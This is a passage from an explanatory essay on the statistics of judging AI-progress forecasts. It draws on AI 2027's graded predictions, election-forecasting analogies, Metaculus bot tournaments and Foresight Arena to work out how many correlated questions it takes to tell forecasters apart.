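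One could reasonably group the ten results into four developments: better models, OpenAI's view of their risks, rapid growth in sales, and little change in public opinion. Participants' forecasts were roughly right on the benchmarks, too low on risk and revenue, and too high on public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

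### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might develop up to and through the automation of AI research in 2027. In early 2026, it graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where a pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It estimated an overall pace of about 0.65. Most of the predictions it could not quantify were on pace.

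The overall figure depends on how related predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as forecast. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this lowered the estimate to 0.65. They had a good reason, since they consider computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. But the choice can shift the scenario's dates by about a year. A pace of 0.65 moves the end of its transition to superintelligence from late 2027 to mid-2029, while 0.84 moves it only to mid-2028.

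Individual grades were uncertain too. For the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Their grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because they had since reduced their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

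The grading and the AI 2025 survey also share evidence, because slower progress than forecast on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 counted against both. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%, and the survey's median forecast for the end of the year was also too high. The fifteen predictions cover about four subjects (coding ability, company finances, research speed and computing power) over less than a year.

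### Misses in separate years

Those who think forecasters underestimate AI can reply that the evidence comes from more than one year, which is a much better argument than the number of questions. Suppose forecasters are calibrated, and each year has an even chance of being faster or slower than they expect. If one shock decides all of a year's questions, there is a 50% chance that progress beats the forecasts on all fifty questions in one year, but only a 3% chance that it beats them in five separate years. Large misses are stronger evidence, since progress has only a 1% chance of beating the forecasters' 90th percentile in two separate years.

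Forecasts for different years count as separate tests only if forecasters had a chance to learn between them. In 2021, Steinhardt's contestants predicted a MATH score of just over 50% for 2025, and Minerva had almost reached it by June 2022. A record score cannot fall, so their forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were already too low as well. Scoring each year separately would count one event as several misses. The tournament's remaining questions carry a similar risk. Some resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A Yes would test the views both groups held in 2022, but it would not show whether they had corrected them since.

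The records described here cover only a few separate periods. The numbers in the last column are judgements about causes and could reasonably be one or two higher or lower.

| Record | Period | Resolved AI questions | Progress compared with forecasts | Separate developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, first round | 2021–22 | 4 | Faster on 3, slower on 1 | 3 |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts | 2022–23 | 2 | About as expected | 1 or 2 |
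| Persuasion tournament, benchmarks and Olympiad | 2022–25 | 4 | Faster | 2 |
| AI 2025 survey | 2025 | 10 | Mixed, much faster on revenue | 4 |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 15 | Slower | 4 |

The case for a lasting bias is strongest for generalist forecasters. The forecasts of Hypermind's forecasters were too low in 2021–22, and those of the tournament's superforecasters were too low in 2022–25. Todd (2026) adds a third period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were too slow.

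Three periods in the same direction would occur one time in eight by chance, and the size of some misses makes chance even less likely as an explanation. But the forecasters were not the same people throughout, the second period contains few AI results, and people are more likely to review old forecasts after a surprise. Todd's groups all made forecasts about the same 18 months, so their agreement is evidence from only one period.

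The evidence that everyone who forecasts AI shares a bias is weaker. *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of published predictions, found that those made about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI's advances. It notes that people who publish striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Superforecasters may be selected in the opposite direction, because their reputations come mostly from questions on which little change was the right answer. These results and Metaculus's mixed record on AI are consistent with the direction of the error depending on who is forecasting.

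A panel that answers new questions at regular intervals would be a better test, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists a repeated survey of experts on AI progress among its projects. The survey's value as evidence of bias will depend on how many non-overlapping periods it covers. A panel that ran through 2025 and 2026, with questions that resolve within six months, would cover four.

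## How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench's general questions and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasters. A gap of 0.02 would matter to anyone choosing between them, but luck can easily move the score on a single question by ten times as much. Detecting a gap that small takes several hundred independent questions, and questions about AI are rarely independent.

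### The power of a comparison

Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average difference then has a standard error of σ√(D/n), where D is the design effect (1 for independent questions). A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap δ must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

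n = D × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × D × σ²/δ².

With a true gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the score differences, the comparison needs about 440 independent questions. If the questions come in clusters of eight and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1 and the number rises to about 1,370. A gap half as large needs four times as many questions, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A gap of 0.05 needs 71 independent questions, or about 220 in clusters of eight.

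The standard deviation depends mostly on how far apart the forecasts are. If an event has a true probability P and the two forecasters say p and q, the score difference has a standard deviation of 2|p − q|√[P(1 − P)]. For two forecasters who are 15 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance, this gives the standard deviation of 0.15 used above.

By the same formula, a test on 64 independent questions, the number in Metaculus's 2023 analysis, has a 19% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02. With a design effect of 3.1, the chance falls to 9%. Any significant result would also exaggerate the gap, because the average difference must exceed 0.037 to be significant if the questions are independent, and 0.065 if they are clustered. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of AIA Forecaster, an AI system, compared it with market prices on 64 live questions in August 2025 and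 concluded that 64 were too few to separate the two.

### Why more questions may never be enough

A larger number of questions helps only if enough of them concern separate developments. If n₀ independent questions would be enough, a record with G equal clusters needs

m = n₀(1 − ρ) / (G − n₀ρ)

questions in each cluster. The denominator has to be positive, so G must exceed n₀ρ. For a gap of 0.02 with ρ = 0.3, that means more than 132 clusters:

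| Clusters | Questions needed in each | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 132 or fewer | no number is enough | – |
| 133 | 562 | 74,746 |
| 140 | 41 | 5,740 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 |
| 442 | 1 | 442 |

Telling two forecasters apart would take almost 75,000 questions if the questions fell into 133 clusters, but a thousand if they fell into 200. With eight clusters, the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting stays above 0.08 even with a million questions. If a year provides about four separate developments, as 2025 arguably did for the AI Digest survey, a record takes about 33 years to reach 133 clusters.

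The correlation here is between score differences, so about 440 questions may still be enough to tell apart two forecasters who disagree in different directions on related questions.

### Fifty states, one election

US presidential elections are an extreme case of this problem, because each one produces about fifty state results on a single night. Grimmer and colleagues studied how many elections it would take to recognise a better forecaster. They began by comparing a forecaster who only names the winner with a pundit who flips a coin, assuming that each has a fixed chance of being right and that all elections are independent. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. One who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years.

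State results add less than their number suggests. If errors are correlated only within an election, the variance derived earlier for correlated questions is divided by the number of elections. For N states in each of T elections, it becomes

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

With ρ = 0.3, the 51 results from one election (fifty states and the District of Columbia) carry as much information as 3.2 independent results. Dividing the states into thousands of counties could raise this only to 3.3 at the same ρ, and Grimmer and colleagues expect errors to be even more strongly correlated between smaller areas.

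They then ran a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew complete electoral maps from it, which kept the correlations between states. Each simulated history contained 1,000 elections, and they generated 40,000 histories. In every election, a perfect forecaster gave the model's true probabilities, while four rivals repeated forecasts that others had published for 2016 or 2020. The table gives the number of elections before the record reliably favours the perfect forecaster:

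| Rival | State Brier scores | State winners called correctly | Squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 |
| PredictIt (a prediction market) | 22 | 23 | 33 |

Using state Brier scores, it takes 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to tell the perfect forecaster apart from a rival. Twenty-two elections contain 1,122 state results. Brier scores require the fewest elections for every rival because they use the stated probabilities, whereas counting correct calls treats a correct call made at 51% the same as one made at 99%. The Cycle is the second easiest rival to beat by state Brier scores but the hardest by electoral votes, so doing well on the average state doesn't guarantee predicting the national result.

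The authors call these numbers optimistic because real conditions change between elections, while conditions in the simulation don't. Their criterion, that the better forecaster is ahead about 95% of the time, is also easier to meet than the power formula's. On a normal approximation, an 80% chance of a significant result would require two to three times as many elections.

A forecasting method that does better over two elections can do worse over the next two. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote in 2008 and 2012, but forecasts based on the economy and other "fundamentals" came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, their average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively.

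### Winners and margins

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He accepts that nobody will ever have enough elections to choose between reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone. But he rejects the claim that it takes decades to show that a forecast beats a coin flip, because that claim is based only on who won. Models based on fundamentals showed that Republicans were heavily favoured in 1984 and Democrats in 1996, and they predicted the margins to within a few points. A coin flip looks competitive only if every election is close and the margin is ignored.

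Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) made a related argument about building models in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. The vote share is informative in both landslides and near-ties. Knowing who won adds almost no information in a landslide, because the winner is so easy to predict, and in a near-tie the winner is almost a matter of luck.

Gelman also published responses from others. Grimmer and colleagues answered that a pundit who could call the obvious elections would be even harder to beat than a coin. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight objected that a coin-flipper would get Wyoming or Connecticut wrong, and suggested comparing forecasters with someone who expects each state to vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi expected a coin-flipper to lose large sums on prediction markets. Morris and Sethi are probably both right, but a coin is easy to beat.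 The estimate of 14 to 22 elections is for telling serious forecasts apart, and Gelman and his critics agree on that.

If an outcome follows a normal distribution and two forecasters disagree slightly about its average, a yes-or-no question with its threshold at the median keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the exact number. The share falls to 44% when the threshold is one standard deviation from the median, and to 13% when it is two away. An exact margin is therefore worth about 1.6 yes-or-no results in an election expected to be close, and almost 8 in an expected landslide. But each election still has only one national error, which shifts the margins in all the states.

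When one release settles many AI questions, their outcomes are correlated, like state results in an election. Adding benchmarks for the same models then helps as little in telling forecasters apart as adding county results would. Conditions also change over time, so today's best forecaster of language-model benchmarks may not be the best at forecasting whatever comes next.

In other ways, AI forecasts are easier to compare. Elections come every four years, while an organiser can open AI questions every month. The electoral college combines state results into one outcome, but benchmarks, revenue and chip prices have separate results, and in 2025 the forecast errors on these subjects were not all in the same direction. Forecasters also disagree more about AI. Rival election forecasts use much the same polls, whereas people who expect fast AI progress and those who expect slow progress can differ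 by 30 percentage points or more on a single question. The figure of 14 to 22 elections therefore can't be converted into a number of years or model releases for AI.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus's bot tournaments show how well about a hundred questions on varied subjects can tell forecasters apart. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the average score of the best bots against professional forecasters in five tournaments. A negative score means the professionals did better.

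| Tournament | Questions compared | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 100 planned | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 122 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 100 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals led in all five, and in three of the first four the interval excluded zero. The bots seemed to improve in late 2024 and then fall back, but this could easily be noise. If the true score had been the same in the first four tournaments, results would vary at least this much about 30% of the time. Averaging the four, with more weight on the more precise results, gives −14.9, with an interval from −20 to −10. This lead would still be significant with a design effect of nine, so the four tournaments together established it beyond reasonable doubt.

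The spring 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the previous one, although the number of questions hardly changed. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score differences fell from about 42 to 18. This could be because the bots' forecasts moved closer to the professionals', or because the questions were easier and both sides were close to certain. The improvement of almost 19 points is 4 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it if the questions were roughly independent.

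Bots that stay the same between tournaments help rule out easier questions as the explanation. Metaculus runs its own bots with a nearly unchanged prompt. Its bot based on OpenAI's o3 model came second in Q2 2025 but finished outside the top twenty in spring 2026. Easier questions alone would not push an old bot down the rankings, so its fall suggests that its competitors had improved. This is only rough evidence, because ranks also depend on who enters.

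The near-tie in spring 2026 is not evidence of equal skill, as Metaculus stresses. With 99 questions and a standard deviation of 18 points, a true gap had to be at least 5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 independent questions, or about seventeen tournaments of that size.

The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions, which would be surprising if each side had an even chance on every question. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. A slightly overconfident forecaster can win often and narrowly, then lose heavily when an unlikely event occurs, so the number of wins is a poor substitute for the average score. Nine of the ten professionals individually outranked every bot, but they were all scored on the same 99 outcomes, so their results are not independent.

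Bots answer far more questions than professionals do, but still not enough to tell close rivals apart. Over the 297 questions of spring 2026, the winning bot averaged 18.9 points (interval 15.2 to 22.6) and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9 (interval 9.2 to 18.6).

### The estimate in Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated in advance how many forecasts they would need. Their benchmark compares AI agents' forecasts with Polymarket prices on general questions. An agent's edge, which they call "Alpha", is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. Assuming events with a 50% chance and forecasts 15 percentage points from the market price, detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes 348 forecasts, or 50 rounds of seven markets. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. The 348 is lower than the 440 above only because they use a one-sided test, which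 checks whether an agent beats the market but not whether it does worse.

They treat the markets as independent, but acknowledge that several markets on one election would require clustered standard errors. Each round consists of popular, heavily traded markets, which may well depend on the same news. With a correlation of just 0.1 between the score differences in a round, the design effect is 1.6, so detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 80 rounds instead of 50.

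The paper's leaderboard names real models, but its scores are simulated and don't measure those models' performance. In the simulation, the best agent had an edge of 0.005 after 50 rounds, with a standard error of 0.004. The authors estimate that detecting edges and deficits of the sizes they simulated would take between 2,200 and 15,500 forecasts.

They also suggest scoring only markets on which the agent clearly disagrees with the price. They claim that bolder forecasts shrink the standard error, but their variance formula implies that they increase it. Bold forecasts can still help, because the difference in scores may grow faster than the standard error. Dropping the other markets afterwards barely changes the test result, because a question on which two forecasters agree exactly adds nothing to the total difference or to its variance.

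### Using the same questions, chosen for disagreement

The easiest improvement is to give both forecasters the same questions. Suppose each forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two answer separate sets of independent questions, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 1,570 questions each. If they answer the same questions, hard ones raise both scores and easy ones lower both. If the resulting correlation between their scores is 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and 440 questions are enough. The forecasts must also date from the same moment, since someone who answers a week after a major model release has an advantage over someone who answered before it. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* uses only forecasts standing when the community prediction becomes public.

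An organiser can save many more questions by choosing ones on which the forecasters disagree. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, one forecaster always says 50%, and the other is always d away from that. The true gap in Brier scores is d² and the standard deviation is d, so the comparison needs 7.85/d² independent questions. That is 785 for a 10-point disagreement, 196 for 20 points and 87 for 30 points. The organiser must choose the questions before they resolve, and the result applies only to disputed questions, not to each forecaster's overall accuracy.

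This makes large disagreements about AI much easier to settle than small differences in skill. If two people are always 30 points apart in the same direction, and ρ is 0.3, forty developments with five questions each are enough. At four developments a year, that takes ten years, compared with more than thirty years for a gap of 0.02. If the truth lies halfway between the two, no number of questions will tell them apart, because both are equally wrong.

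### Numbers instead of thresholds

Asking for a number or a date preserves information that a yes-or-no question about a threshold loses. In 2022, a score of 50.3% on MATH surprised Hypermind's forecasters. A question about whether the score would pass 15% would have resolved Yes at either 15.1% or 50.3%. A scorer can use the exact result to distinguish a forecaster who was slightly too low from one who missed a breakthrough.

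Metaculus's first two bot tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Ben Wilson and John Bash of Metaculus report that the third added numerical and multiple-choice ones. With numerical questions, though, a single extreme result can dominate an average, as the two graphics-card questions did in Prieto's analysis, and a poor input form can make forecasts look overconfident. Each numerical question also still gives only one result, so ten benchmark questions settled by the same release remain closely related.

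### Joint and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can state how they think outcomes are related, and an analyst can then score the whole set as one forecast. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance to each of two benchmarks being passed. The first considers the results independent, and so gives 25% to each of the four combinations. The second gives 45% to both being passed, 45% to neither, and 5% to each of the other two combinations. Their Brier scores on the individual benchmarks will always be identical, but their joint forecasts differ. If both benchmarks are passed, the second person gave that outcome 1.8 times as much probability as the first. If only one is passed, the first gave the outcome five times as much as the second.

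A complete joint forecast for ten benchmarks needs 1,023 probabilities, which is impractical. Conditional forecasts on one shared development need only 21: one for the development, ten for the benchmarks if it happens and ten if it doesn't. For example, someone might give a breakthrough a 25% chance, and each benchmark a 90% chance of falling with it and 10% without it. Each benchmark then has an overall chance of 30%, as in the opening example about AI records. If the breakthrough comes and all ten benchmarks fall, scoring them separately at 30% counts ten large errors. Scoring the conditional forecast counts one surprise, the breakthrough at 25%, and ten good forecasts at 90%. The conditional forecast implies a chance of almost 9% that all ten fall, compared with six in a million if the benchmarks were independent.

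Conditional forecasts are the most direct remedy for a shared shock, because the forecaster supplies the dependence between outcomes, which an analyst cannot estimate from a short record. If the conditional probabilities are right and cover all the dependence, the remaining errors are uncorrelated, just as they are when each forecast is made after the previous outcome is known. The conditioning event is hard to define, however. "A breakthrough" is too vague to resolve, so the organiser needs something measurable, such as a rise of a certain size in an index of AI capabilities. The forecasts for the branch that doesn't happen also remain untested.

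Some checks on forecasters don't require outcomes, such as whether two probabilities that should add up to a third actually do. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* found that the professionals' median forecasts for the two added up to 1.02 times the third on average, and the top bots' added up to 1.24 times. A shared shock can't explain that difference, because the check doesn't depend on what happened. Such checks can expose a weak forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is good, because consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

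Revisions also provide information about a forecaster before a long-range question resolves. Gelman and colleagues explain that a rational forecaster's next change should be unpredictable, and that forecasts should move only as much as they reduce uncertainty. For a question that starts at 50%, the squared changes up to and including resolution should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecast that goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 90% before resolving Yes has a total of 0.51. One such question is weak evidence, but a consistent excess across many would show that a forecaster overreacts to AI news, though not whether the original forecasts were right.

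### Spreading questions over years

An organiser can create more clusters by spreading the questions over several years. If score differences have a correlation of 0.3 within a year and none between years, 64 questions asked in a single year give as much information as about 3 independent questions. Asking 16 a year over four years raises that to about 12, and asking 8 a year over eight years raises it to about 21.

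Each batch of questions should resolve before the next one opens. Questions that open in 2026, 2027 and 2028 but all resolve in 2030 will share whatever happens in 2029, so different start dates alone don't make them independent. The drawback of spacing out the batches is that the forecasters may change along the way. Developers of AI bots, for example, replace the underlying model every few months, so a long record covers a series of different bots.

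A formula from survey design gives the best number of questions to ask about each development. If finding a new development takes c times as much work as writing one more question, then for a fixed amount of work the average is most precise with √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ] questions per development. With c = 5 and ρ = 0.3, that is between three and four. Many AI question sets instead have dozens of questions on a few widely watched developments.

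Fixing the clusters before the questions resolve prevents anyone from choosing a convenient grouping afterwards, though it adds no information. Alongside the clusters, the organiser can publish the correlation assumed for each one and the smallest gap between forecasters that the question set could detect.
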